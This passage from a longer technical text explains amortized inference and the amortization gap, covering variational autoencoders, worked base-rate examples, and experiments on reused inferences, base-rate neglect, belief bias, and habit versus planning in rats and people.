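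Shu and colleagues also tried the opposite. Replacing an encoder of two 300-unit layers with one of three 1,000-unit layers increased the inference gap on new MNIST images from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and worsened the decoder's fit by 0.5 nats. They present this as a counterexample to Cremer and colleagues' finding that encoder overfitting did not harm the decoder's fit to new images.

The larger encoder improved answers in one study and worsened them in the other because Cremer and colleagues measured the improvement on training images. A shared mapping must be flexible enough to fit its training queries, but the more closely it fits them, the more it can go wrong on new queries. Fitting an answer separately to each query avoids this conflict because it learns nothing from other queries.

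More varied training data can ease the conflict. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, suggest that encoders overfit more than decoders because an encoder sees the same images on every pass through the data, while the decoder receives fresh random samples of the hidden causes. They trained a diffusion model on the original images and used it to generate new ones. Encoders trained on the generated images had a smaller amortization gap on real test images than encoders trained on the originals. Generating about ten times as many images as were in the original set gave nearly the full improvement in the bound.

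In the same study, widening the layers next to the hidden causes helped, but widening the other layers made performance on new images worse unless the number of hidden causes was already large. A bigger network can therefore have a larger or smaller amortization gap, depending on which part grows and on the data.

### Gaps that come from the design

Some amortization gaps remain no matter how large the network is or how long it trains, because its input leaves out relevant evidence. Suppose rainy nights tend to come in runs. Tuesday morning's lawn is evidence of whether it rained on Monday night, but so are the lawns on Monday and Wednesday mornings. A network given only Tuesday's observation has to give the same answer for every wet Tuesday, whether the rest of the week was wet or dry. Its best answer is a compromise between those cases.

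Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, work out when a function of this kind can do as well as fitting each hidden variable separately. They prove that it can in what they call simple hierarchical models, where, roughly, each observation has its own hidden cause. Giving the function more of the data can help in other models, but they show that the gap can't be closed in some, including hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on the one before.

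A mapping can also receive all the relevant data and then discard part of it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict a curve from a set of measured points. The usual design converts each point into a list of numbers and averages the lists, which loses information about how certain the answer should be. Also averaging products of those numbers preserves that information in the case the paper analyses. In its experiments, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.81}$ with the usual design and $n^{-1.75}$ with the new one, where $n$ is the number of points. Ten times as many points would therefore make the gap about 6 times smaller with the usual design and about 56 times smaller with the new one.

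Another option is to let the mapping vary more from one query to the next. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input. They tested it on an artificial problem with two hidden causes, where they knew the true process and could compare answers with the exact posterior. The bound rose from about −7.8 to −6.4 nats. A standard encoder needed about 116 parameters to do as well as this system did with 68. They measured this on the training data, but the method also improved the bound on new images from three standard collections.

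The second network's parameters are fixed after training and shared across all inputs, so this is still amortization, with a better-designed mapping. Semi-amortized methods also reduce the gap, but they use more computation on every query.

Amortization gaps also occur outside variational autoencoders. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks often use sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Finding the best combination takes a search, but the encoder usually estimates it in one simple step. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats this as amortized inference with an amortization gap. The encoder can choose the wrong features even when the dictionary is perfect.

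### An invented example with a base rate

The following invented example uses a much smaller mapping, so readers can follow an amortization gap by hand.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a positive test is 20 times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who does not. The prior log-odds of disease are $\ln(1/99) = -4.60$, and the log of the likelihood ratio is $\ln 20 = 3.00$. Bayes' rule adds them with a weight of one each. The total is −1.60, so a patient who tests positive has a 17% probability of having the disease.

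Now suppose that a system adds the same two numbers with weights that must sum to 1:

$$\text{answer} = w \times \text{prior log-odds} + (1 - w) \times \text{evidence log-odds}$$

The system has to use one value of $w$ for every query, and it learns this value from training queries. In those queries the prior and evidence log-odds vary independently around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_p = 1$ for the prior and $\sigma_e = 2$ for the evidence. The error on a query is $(1 - w)$ times the prior log-odds plus $w$ times the evidence log-odds. With the squared error as a simple substitute for the divergence, the average loss is

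$$(1-w)^2 \sigma_p^2 + w^2 \sigma_e^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 0.2$$

The best weights are 0.2 for the prior and 0.8 for the evidence. The evidence varied more in training, so underweighting it would have caused larger errors than underweighting the prior.

These weights work well for many of the training queries. If half of the patients have the disease, the exact answer after a positive test is 95% and the mapping gives 92%. With a base rate of 1%, the mapping computes log odds of 0.2 × (−4.60) + 0.8 × 3.00 = 1.48, which is a probability of 81%, while the exact answer is 17%. A base rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the middle of the training range, so such queries were extremely rare in training and barely affected the weights.

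If the spreads in training were reversed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the prior log-odds and 1 for the evidence, the best weights would be 0.8 for the prior and 0.2 for the evidence. The answer to the same question would then be 4%, which is too low instead of too high.

For this one query, weights of about 0.605 for the prior and 0.395 for the evidence give the correct 17%. The permitted form can produce any probability, so the approximation gap is zero and the whole error is amortization gap, which is about 1 nat for the 81% answer. Using the new weights for every query would not solve the problem, because with a base rate of 50% they would give 77% instead of 95%. In this toy case, weights of 1 and 1 are always right, but the rule that the weights must sum to 1 excludes them. In a large network, the limits that force such compromises are much harder to identify.

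The direction of the error depended entirely on what was common in training. Seen alone, the 81% answer might look to a psychologist like base-rate neglect, and the 4% answer like a failure to use evidence. The same formula and training objective produced both.

A system could also learn both mappings, one from each kind of query, and choose between them based on a question's wording. Suppose a question beginning "This patient has tested positive" triggers the mapping with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and one beginning "One patient in a hundred has this disease" triggers the mapping with 0.8 and 0.2. Given the same facts in both questions, the system would answer 81% to the first and 4% to the second. If it bet by these answers, it would pay 81 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is ill, then sell it for 4 cents, losing 77 cents whether or not the patient is ill. More training on the same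 two kinds of query would not remove the contradiction, because each mapping already has the best weights for the queries it learned from.

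## Reused inferences in human judgement

If people reuse earlier inferences, their answer to a question should depend on which questions they have already answered. Gershman and Goodman tested this with a story about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal.

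The questions that matter most involve five people. Call them a general, a colonel and a major who both report to the general, and two captains who report to the colonel. In the simple question, participants learned whether each captain had defected and judged whether the colonel had. In the complex question, they learned about the captains and the major and judged whether the general had defected. One way to answer the complex question is to judge the colonel first and then combine the result with the news about the major:

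$$P(G \mid M, c) = \sum_{C} P(G \mid C, M)\, \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid c)}\, P(C \mid c)$$

Here $G$, $C$ and $M$ stand for the general, the colonel and the major, and $c$ for what is known about the captains. The last factor is the answer to the simple question, so someone who has already answered that question can put the stored answer into the sum.

Gershman and Goodman recruited 146 people online and gave them six questions each. Half answered the simple question before the complex one, and half answered it after. Participants guessed whether the officer had defected and rated their confidence, which the researchers converted into a probability. On average, these probabilities correlated closely with the exact ones (r = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The researchers then put each person's own answer to the simple question into the formula to predict their answer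 to the complex one. The predictions correlated with the actual answers when the simple question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came second (r = −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of 73).

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the answers, but even perfect reuse might not produce a much higher correlation. If the captains and the major have all defected, the exact answers are 84% for the colonel and 80% for the general. Someone who wrongly put the colonel at 60%, but did the rest correctly, would put the general at 73%. Even answers of 0% and 100% for the colonel would only move the general between 50% and 84%. Ordinary noise in people's responses could easily hide differences of this size.

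The researchers also used a control question with the same structure as the complex one, but participants never saw its simple part. Predictions for it did not correlate with the answers for either question order, so it's unlikely that one group was just more consistent in general. It's less clear why the order should matter so much, because someone who starts with the complex question could keep the intermediate result for later. Gershman and Goodman conjecture that there are several ways to answer the complex question, and that people use the answer about the colonel mainly when they already have it.

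Reuse should also save time. In a second experiment, 134 people made quick choices without rating their confidence, and the researchers analysed the 103 who chose the more probable answer to the complex question. They measured how much faster each person answered that question than the control. This advantage was larger when the simple question had come first, and it was reliably above zero only in that order. However, the paper uses two labels for the complex question. Under one label, the question came fifth in both orders, but under the other it came last for one group and third for the other, in which case practice with the task could explain some of the speed-up.

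### Carrying an error forward

The officers' story has few possibilities, and participants knew all the probabilities. Dasgupta's *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019) describes three experiments with too many possibilities for anyone to list. Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Noah Goodman and Samuel Gershman published them in 2018, and Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues had already reported the first two in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017). Participants imagined a friend looking at a photograph and naming one object in it, such as a table. They then had 20 seconds to judge the probability that the photograph also showed an object whose name began with a certain letter. With 1,000 kinds of object and 26 objects in a scene, there are $10^{78}$ combinations.

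Some participants saw examples in the question and judged the probability of "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C", or of "a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other object beginning with C". Both questions mean the same as the one without examples, because the examples all begin with C. People nevertheless give higher estimates after likely examples and lower estimates after unlikely ones.

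Dasgupta explains this by supposing that people imagine one object after another and answer with the share of those objects that fits the question. Each new object replaces the last one if it is more probable in the scene, and otherwise replaces it only some of the time. A person who starts from a chair will probably reject a toothbrush, which is less likely to be near a table, and stay with an object that starts with C. A person who starts from a canoe will accept the toothbrush and move away from objects that start with C. The starting point would stop mattering if people imagined enough objects, but they seem to stop early.

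This gave the researchers a way to plant an error in one answer and look for it in the next. In the first experiment, 84 people answered such a question and then a broader one about the same photograph, for example the probability of an object beginning with C or R. The second question never contained examples, so its wording did not depend on how the first had been put. The average answers, after the researchers excluded six people, were:

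| Examples in the first question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely objects | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| None | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Unlikely objects | 31.4 | 46.4 |

Unlikely examples lowered the first answer by about 18 points and the second by about 10, so a little over half of the error carried over. The effect of likely examples almost disappeared in these averages. But in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between objects, the second answer was about 4 points higher after likely examples and about 8 points lower after unlikely ones.

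The second experiment, with 80 people, included pairs of questions with no letter in common, such as C followed by T or R, to check whether people simply tend to follow one low number with another. Errors in the first and second answers correlated at 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and at 0.15 when they did not. Repetition of numbers alone would have produced the same correlation in both cases.

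The second experiment also tested whether people store all the objects they imagined or only the resulting number. Participants had to remember three digits during either the first or the second question, which should leave them less capacity for imagining objects. If people store only the number, remembering digits should do the most harm during the first question, because a number based on fewer objects is more biased. If they store the objects, it should do the most harm during the second question, when there are fewer new objects to dilute the old ones.

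For questions that shared a letter, the carry-over was 0.8 standard deviations with the digits at the first question and 0.56 with the digits at the second. Dasgupta concludes that people reuse the number, but the evidence for this is thin. In the regression, the shifts were 5.8 and 5.3 points after likely examples and 6.9 and 3.2 after unlikely ones, each with a standard error of about 2.2. Another result is better evidence for reuse in general. When people had to hold the digits in memory during the second question, they remembered them better if that question shared a letter with the first, apparently because reusing the earlier answer left them more spare capacity.

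In the third experiment, with 100 people, the letter stayed the same but the photograph changed. The first question might be about a photograph with a rug, and the second about one with a curtain, which tends to appear among similar objects, or with a car. Likely examples in the first question still raised the second answer when the photographs were similar, but the researchers found no reliable effect when they were dissimilar. Both effects were small (0.17 and 0.11 standard deviations), and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment is weak evidence that people choose sensibly when to reuse an answer.

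### Neglecting the evidence or the base rate

Reusing the last answer can explain why an error carries over from one question to the next, but not why people neglect the base rate in some kinds of problem and the evidence in others. Dasgupta reviews the long history of both kinds of neglect.

Ward Edwards and his students asked people to imagine 100 bags of poker chips, some mostly red and some mostly blue. Participants knew the proportions, saw a few chips from one bag, and reported the probability of each kind of bag by dividing 100 metal washers between two pegs. They consistently revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, an error psychologists call conservatism. For example, if the two kinds of bag are equally common and contain 70% and 30% red chips, a sample of eight red chips and four blue gives a 97% probability that the bag is mostly red. A person who gave the evidence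 half its proper weight would say 84%.

Kahneman and Tversky found the opposite error with a description of a man named Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles and takes no interest in politics. They told one group of participants that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another that the set had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. On average, the first group gave a 55% probability that Jack was an engineer, and the second gave 50%. However strong the evidence in the description, the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of 5.4. If 50% is right for the set with 30 engineers, the answer for the other set should be 84%.

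One early explanation of conservatism was that people misjudge how much samples vary. This doesn't explain conservatism after a single chip, because the experimenter has told people its probability. Another explanation was that people avoid extreme answers, but in some studies conservatism changed between conditions even though the correct answer stayed the same. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people neglect base rates because they judge how closely Jack resembles a typical engineer. That would explain why people ignore the base rate, but not why they underweight the chips.

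In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta and colleagues explain both errors with a recognition model of limited capacity, a small neural network that takes the priors, likelihoods and observed data and outputs a posterior probability. In their simulations of the poker-chip studies, all this information passes through a hidden layer of only two units, so the network can't follow Bayes' rule for every combination of inputs. Like the encoder of a variational autoencoder, it learns without feedback about the correct answers.

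Because the network has too few units, it responds too weakly to both the prior and the evidence. As in the invented base-rate example, it underweights whichever varied less in its training problems more heavily. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to show the same pattern.

They tested this by changing the query distribution in an experiment, and found that they could control which of the two errors appeared. This is the most specific evidence for the theory, since someone who follows a fixed procedure should make the same error whatever problems came before. The theory is harder to test when the query distribution comes from ordinary life. For the problem about Jack, it is everything a participant has learned about people and their jobs, which an experimenter can't measure. If researchers may assume whatever history suits an error, the theory can explain any error after the fact, so its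 real support has to come from experiments in which researchers set the history.

Dasgupta and colleagues also use the theory to explain memory effects like those in the photograph experiments. Because queries share parameters, learning from one question changes the answers to others. This helps with a problem left open by the third photograph experiment, in which the researchers selected similar photographs by comparing exact posteriors that participants could not have known. A network doesn't need this comparison because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs.

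### Belief bias

Dasgupta and colleagues extend the theory to belief bias, in which people judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, a review of research on these subjects, gives a pair of examples:

- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

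Both arguments have the same invalid form. In the first, every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette even if the premises are true. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* reports that people frequently accept the first argument and usually reject the second.

Amortization could explain why people judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. In everyday life, sound arguments usually have believable conclusions, so a mapping learned from everyday arguments would give weight to believability and would mostly be right to do so. It would make errors when an experimenter deliberately pairs valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, or invalid arguments with believable ones, which rarely happens elsewhere.

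*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* lists several other accounts that explain the same judgements without a learned mapping. In one, people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. In another, people reason first and use their beliefs only when the premises allow the conclusion without requiring it. In a third, people build a mental picture of the premises and look for counterexamples only if they dislike the conclusion. All of these predict that people will accept the first cigarette argument more often than the second, so this result doesn't distinguish them from amortization. Testing the effect of practice might. If people practised on arguments whose believability didn't predict their validity, a learned mapping should adapt and the bias should shrink, even for topics the practice did not cover.

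### Sampling and noise

A different explanation of people's errors is that they judge probabilities from a few remembered or imagined cases, without reusing earlier inferences. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) starts from the fact that small samples give absurd estimates. Someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut shy, a fairground game, and knocked the coconut off with it would conclude that the coconut always falls. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost certain of estimating a probability to within two percentage points.

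Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this by combining the sample with a general expectation about probabilities. If an event occurs in $k$ of $N$ samples, the estimate is

$$\frac{k + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ expresses the expectation. With $\beta = 1$, the coconut player's estimate becomes 2/3. On average, for an event of probability $p$, the formula gives

$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,p + \frac{2\beta}{N + 2\beta} \times \frac{1}{2}$$

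This is a weighted average of the right answer and one half. With ten samples and $\beta = 1$, people should on average estimate a 10% chance as 17% and a 90% chance as 83%. They would avoid extremes without having learned anything about the type of question.

An earlier model, probability theory plus noise, predicts the same averages. It assumes that people count cases in memory by the correct rule but misread each one with probability $d$, so the average estimate is $(1 - 2d)p + d$. The two formulas agree when $d = \beta/(N + 2\beta)$, which is one twelfth in the example above. Zhu and colleagues therefore see the noise as a sensible correction for small samples. The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities and the distribution of estimates. In two new experiments, the Bayesian Sampler fitted people's average judgements better, but which model best fitted the distributions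 of individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people take.

Both models predict that people's probability estimates will be incoherent in a specific way. Suppose a person estimates the probability of hitting the coconut, of hitting it and knocking it off, and of hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first. If the person uses the same number of samples for each estimate, their sum will exceed the first by $d$ on average, whatever the subject. With the single remembered throw, the estimates are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the excess is 1/3. But the models predict that estimates for rain and no rain will add up to 100% on average. If people used a learned mapping instead, the size of such discrepancies would depend on which questions they had practised.

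Much of the data on conservatism doesn't distinguish the sampling models from amortization. In a meta-analysis of urn and poker-chip studies with equal priors, Daniel Benjamin found that people underweight the evidence more when there is more of it and when each item is more informative. The Bayesian Sampler produces the same pattern. With ten samples and $\beta = 1$, one red chip from the bags described above moves the average answer to 67% instead of 70%, which gives the evidence about 82% of its proper weight. Eight red chips and four blue move it to 89% instead of 97%, a weight of about 61%.

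The two kinds of error can be told apart when the priors are unequal. If a hypothesis has a prior of 10%, and the evidence is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the exact posterior is 25%. Someone who gives the evidence half its weight will say 16%. The Bayesian Sampler's average answer, with the same settings as before, is 29%, which is too high because the model pulls every answer towards one half. This pull can't move an answer past one half, so it can't by itself explain why a person gives 80% when the right answer is 17%. For that, the samples would have to be unrepresentative.

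Sampling models that start afresh for each question have more difficulty explaining the effects of question order, though they can be adapted. Dasgupta notes that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, who developed the probability theory plus noise model, explain such effects by supposing that samples recently retrieved for one question contaminate the next, which would carry errors forward. Contamination alone would not explain why people answered faster after the simple question about the officers, or remembered more digits when two questions overlapped. One would expect both results if people had already done part of the work.

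### Fixed rules and mixtures of rules

People might instead have a set of simple rules and use a different one for each kind of problem, such as judging Jack by resemblance and adjusting cautiously for poker chips. This fits both errors but doesn't explain how people choose a rule. Dasgupta objects that most theories of this choice need feedback about which rules have worked. Yet people readily say how likely it is that a new machine could turn a rose into a blackbird, a question for which no feedback exists.

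In laboratory studies with urns and chips, the estimated weight on the prior usually lies between zero and one, so a single rule that ignores base rates is too extreme. But that average can hide two groups of people. *When fast logic meets slow belief* describes work by Pennycook and Thompson in which base-rate neglect came from a mixture of two strategies. People relied either on the base rate or on the description, and more often on the description. The paper suggests that belief bias may be a similar mixture. If so, individual answers should fall into two clusters, one near each strategy's answer. A single recognition model that underweights the base rate would instead put most answers in one cluster between them. Averages alone can't distinguish these two patterns, and a theory that fits the averages may not describe any individual.

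Later work has also studied base-rate neglect over a series of observations. If people underweight their prior belief every time they update it, early evidence should lose influence. Suppose that each red bead doubles the odds that an urn is mostly red, each blue bead halves them, and the two kinds of urn are equally common at first. After two red beads and one blue, the exact probability is 67% in any order. Someone who gives the previous log-odds a weight of 0.8 at each step will say 58% if the blue bead comes last and 69% if it comes first. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested for such order effects with an urn-and-bead task that paid people in a way that rewarded stating their real beliefs. They thought evidence was lacking for any unified theory of base-rate neglect, at least for beliefs held over a long time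 or outside the laboratory. Their task varied the order of the beads but not the mix of problems people had practised, so it bears more on how the neglect accumulates than on whether people learned it.

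## Habits, cached values and fast perception in the brain

Research on animal habits is a good place to look for errors that come from reusing old answers, because an experimenter can control nearly everything a laboratory rat has learned about a lever. With people, an experimenter can't know everything they have learned about, for example, engineers and lawyers. In a habit, the stored answer is the value of an action, meaning how much reward it should eventually bring.

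### Two ways to value an action

Model-free learning stores a number for each action in each situation and adjusts it with experience. Model-based planning instead stores what each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it is time to choose. The first is a form of caching and the second a form of direct optimization. A common model-free rule is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

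$Q(s, a)$ is the stored value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error $\delta$ is the reward plus the discounted stored value of the best next action, minus $Q(s, a)$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one error changes the stored value.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) uses the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever to drop food into a tray, then goes to the tray to eat. Suppose the food is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ is one half, and both stored values start at 0. On the first trial, pressing brings no immediate reward and leads to an action with a stored value of 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0. Eating the food then raises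 the value of going to the tray to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing leads to an action worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.25, and on the third it rises to 0.5. The reward changes the value of the earlier action gradually, over several trials.

Dopamine neurons behave much as this rule would suggest. They respond at first to a reward and later to whatever predicts it.

A planner can learn from one trial that pressing brings food and that going to the tray brings a meal, and it can combine the two facts immediately. But it has to combine them again for every choice.

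### Food the animal no longer wants

To find out which method a rat is using, experimenters make the rat stop wanting the food without letting it learn anything new about the lever. They first train hungry rats to press the lever for food. Then they let the rats eat their fill of that food, or make them ill after they eat it. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and deliver no food.

A planning rat should press less because it can work out that pressing leads to food it doesn't want, while a rat that relies on a stored value should keep pressing because nothing has corrected that value. Drummond and Niv (2020) describe an older version of this contrast. Edward Tolman proposed that animals learn which outcome an action brings, so they should adjust when the outcome's value changes and stop when the action no longer produces it. Edward Thorndike proposed that reward strengthens the tendency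 to repeat an action, without the animal having to represent the outcome.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less often for a devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as often as rats that still want the food. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

Extensive training does not make every action habitual. When rats learn two actions that bring two different foods, lever pressing stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Going to the food tray, the last action before the food, also stays sensitive, so an overtrained rat may press the lever for a devalued food but make less effort to collect it. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe the evidence on tray visits as less persuasive. In the experiment they show, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain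 lesions.

Other lesion studies suggest that the two methods depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task almost normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

The stored value has an amortization gap by design because it depends on the situation and the action, but not on how much the rat currently wants the food. More training makes the value more accurate for hungry rats but not for sated ones.

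### Choosing by uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain chooses between planning and cached values by using whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, the planner and the cache each produce a probability distribution for the value of every action. For each action, the model uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. It then chooses actions with higher values more often.

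The planner's and the cache's estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner is more certain early in training because each new experience immediately improves its estimates for all actions, whereas the cache passes information back one action at a time and learns less from the same experience. But the planner has to take shortcuts to search through many possible futures, which adds some error at each step, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. Both methods give less weight to old experience, since the task might have changed, so neither ever becomes fully certain.

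These assumptions reproduce the pattern in rats. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and after enough training the cache's uncertainty falls below the planner's. Going to the tray takes one less step of search, so the planner's uncertainty stays lower than the cache's. With two actions and two foods, the rat's experience is spread more thinly, which increases the cache's uncertainty more than the planner's. In the simulations, only actions under the planner's control were sensitive to devaluation.

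The match is only qualitative, since the researchers simplified the tasks and did not try to fit the rats' exact response rates. The switch to habits also depends on the assumption that each search step adds error. Without that error, the planner would presumably stay more certain than the habit system throughout, because it makes better use of the same data.

In some experiments, devaluation affects an action only if the animal has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn the food's new value. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that tasting the food makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets it take over from the cache. Their theory predicts that rats with lesions that disable the cache should not need to taste the food first, so finding that they do could count against it.

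Choosing by uncertainty does not protect a rat from the devaluation error. If the food is made unpleasant without letting the rat press the lever and get it, the cached value becomes wrong, but neither the value nor its variance changes.

### The two-step task

People's reactions to lucky accidents can show which method they use. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 adults each made 201 pairs of choices in a brain scanner. The first choice was between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

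Suppose that character A leads to a pink screen with probability 0.7 and a blue one with probability 0.3, and that these probabilities are reversed for B. A participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen, and wins a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because it led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the value of the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 and the pink screen stays at 0.5, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

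Participants showed both effects. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but this also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The researchers then fitted a model that mixes model-free and model-based values, and the median weights were 61% and 39%, respectively. People varied widely, and only seven of the 17 individually showed positive effects of both kinds.

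The exact proportions reflect this task more than they reflect people in general. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave participants little incentive to plan, and that researchers later built a version in which planning earns more reward. Still, a later study of alcohol use disorder, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, also found both effects. Daw and colleagues had mentioned the proposal that compulsive drug use comes from abnormally strong habits, but in the later study the balance between the two methods was unrelated to the severity of a person's disorder.

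In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free values and values computed by planning, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. This complicated the idea of two separate systems, because activity there usually follows the model-free prediction error and researchers had taken it as the signature of a purely model-free learner. Brain scans of this type can't separate dopamine from other causes of activity, so the signal may combine several sources.

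Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner might help train the cache. If errors in the planner's predictions can adjust the stored tendencies, the brain can memorize the actions the planner selects and later repeat them without planning. Machine-learning researchers use the term distillation for training a fast mapping on a slower procedure's answers. In the brain, a habit might begin this way, but its stored answer could still go out of date, as it does for the rat that no longer wants the food.

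### Storing where an action leads

Between storing values and storing single steps, a system can store the situations it expects to reach. Machine-learning researchers call this the successor representation. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might learn about several types of reward, shows how it follows from the definition of value. Let $\mathbf{r}$ list the reward in each situation and let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one. The value of every situation is then

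$$\mathbf{V} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma T\mathbf{r} + \gamma^2 T^2\mathbf{r} + \cdots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)\,\mathbf{r} = M\mathbf{r}$$

The matrix $M$ contains the expected total time a system will spend in each situation from each starting point, with later visits counting for less. Building $M$ takes many steps of prediction, but once it is stored, one multiplication by the rewards gives the values. If a reward changes, the same $M$ gives the correct new values immediately.

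$M$ becomes out of date if the connections between situations change. Suppose that room A leads to room B and then to a room with $10, while room D leads to room E and then to a room with $1. If someone swaps the two prizes, a person with a stored $M$ only has to learn the new prizes to see that D is now better. If someone instead swaps the passages, so that B leads to the $1 and E to the $10, the person may learn this by starting in B and E. But the stored predictions for A and D still include the old final rooms, so the person will still prefer A.

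A planner should handle both changes equally well, whereas a cache of values should fail at both because the person has not started from A or D since the change. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested this with 58 people who played 20 games of roughly this kind. The participants watched sequences of images that led to rewards, then saw changed sequences that started from the middle image, and then said which starting image they preferred. They adjusted their preferences less, and took longer to answer, after a change in connections than after a change in rewards.

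The participants still adjusted considerably when the connections changed, which a stored $M$ alone can't explain. A mixture of the successor representation and planning fitted the results, and participants may have answered more slowly because they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date.

Participants learned new connections and new rewards at about the same rate, which is evidence against the explanation that new connections are just harder to learn. A second experiment, in which people made choices rather than watched images, included a change in rewards that altered which choice was best at the second stage. For example, someone who has always taken the door to $5 might discover $10 behind another door in the same room. Only a reward has changed, but the stored predictions for the starting room assume the old choice of door. *Rigid reduced successor representation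 as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people had difficulty with this change too, which is hard to explain as a problem with learning connections because the connections stayed the same.

This weakens some of the evidence for planning. A system with a stored $M$ would pass the ordinary devaluation test and show the planner's pattern in the two-step task, so these results don't show that an animal or person is working through consequences step by step. Researchers still don't know how people learn the successor representation. According to Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, most work has assumed people learn it by a rule like the model-free one above, without testing that assumption against alternatives.

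### Do people form habits this way?

The best evidence that practice turns planning into habit comes from rats, and researchers have struggled to reproduce it in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. They used variants of four published tasks, and two of the attempts were replications of the one earlier study that had found the effect. The two-step study also found no trend towards habit over its 201 trials, but its constantly changing rewards were meant to prevent one.

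Because of these failures, the shift from planning to caching seen in rats is not yet an established account of human habits. The failures are still consistent with people having habits, because an hour or even several days of pressing buttons may be too little practice, and participants who know they are in an experiment may think more carefully than they do at home.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig raised another objection in 2019, arguing that habits involve no stored values. In their model, taking an action in a situation makes the animal more likely to repeat it in that situation, whether or not a reward follows. A separate, goal-directed process determines which actions the animal repeats in the first place. The model also explains why overtrained rats ignore devaluation, since their habits store no value that devaluation could change.

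Consistent with this view, participants in the two-step task tended to repeat their previous first choice whatever its outcome, in addition to showing the two effects of reward. The usual devaluation experiments can't settle the matter because rats press the lever often and receive food for it, so both repetition and reward would strengthen pressing. The views differ when an animal repeats an action often for little reward, because the action's stored value would fall while a habit built by repetition would grow stronger.

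In both accounts, the brain saves computation by reusing something from the past. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's account, it stores a choice, which contains even less information than a cached value about why the action was once a good idea.

### A fast guess and a slower correction

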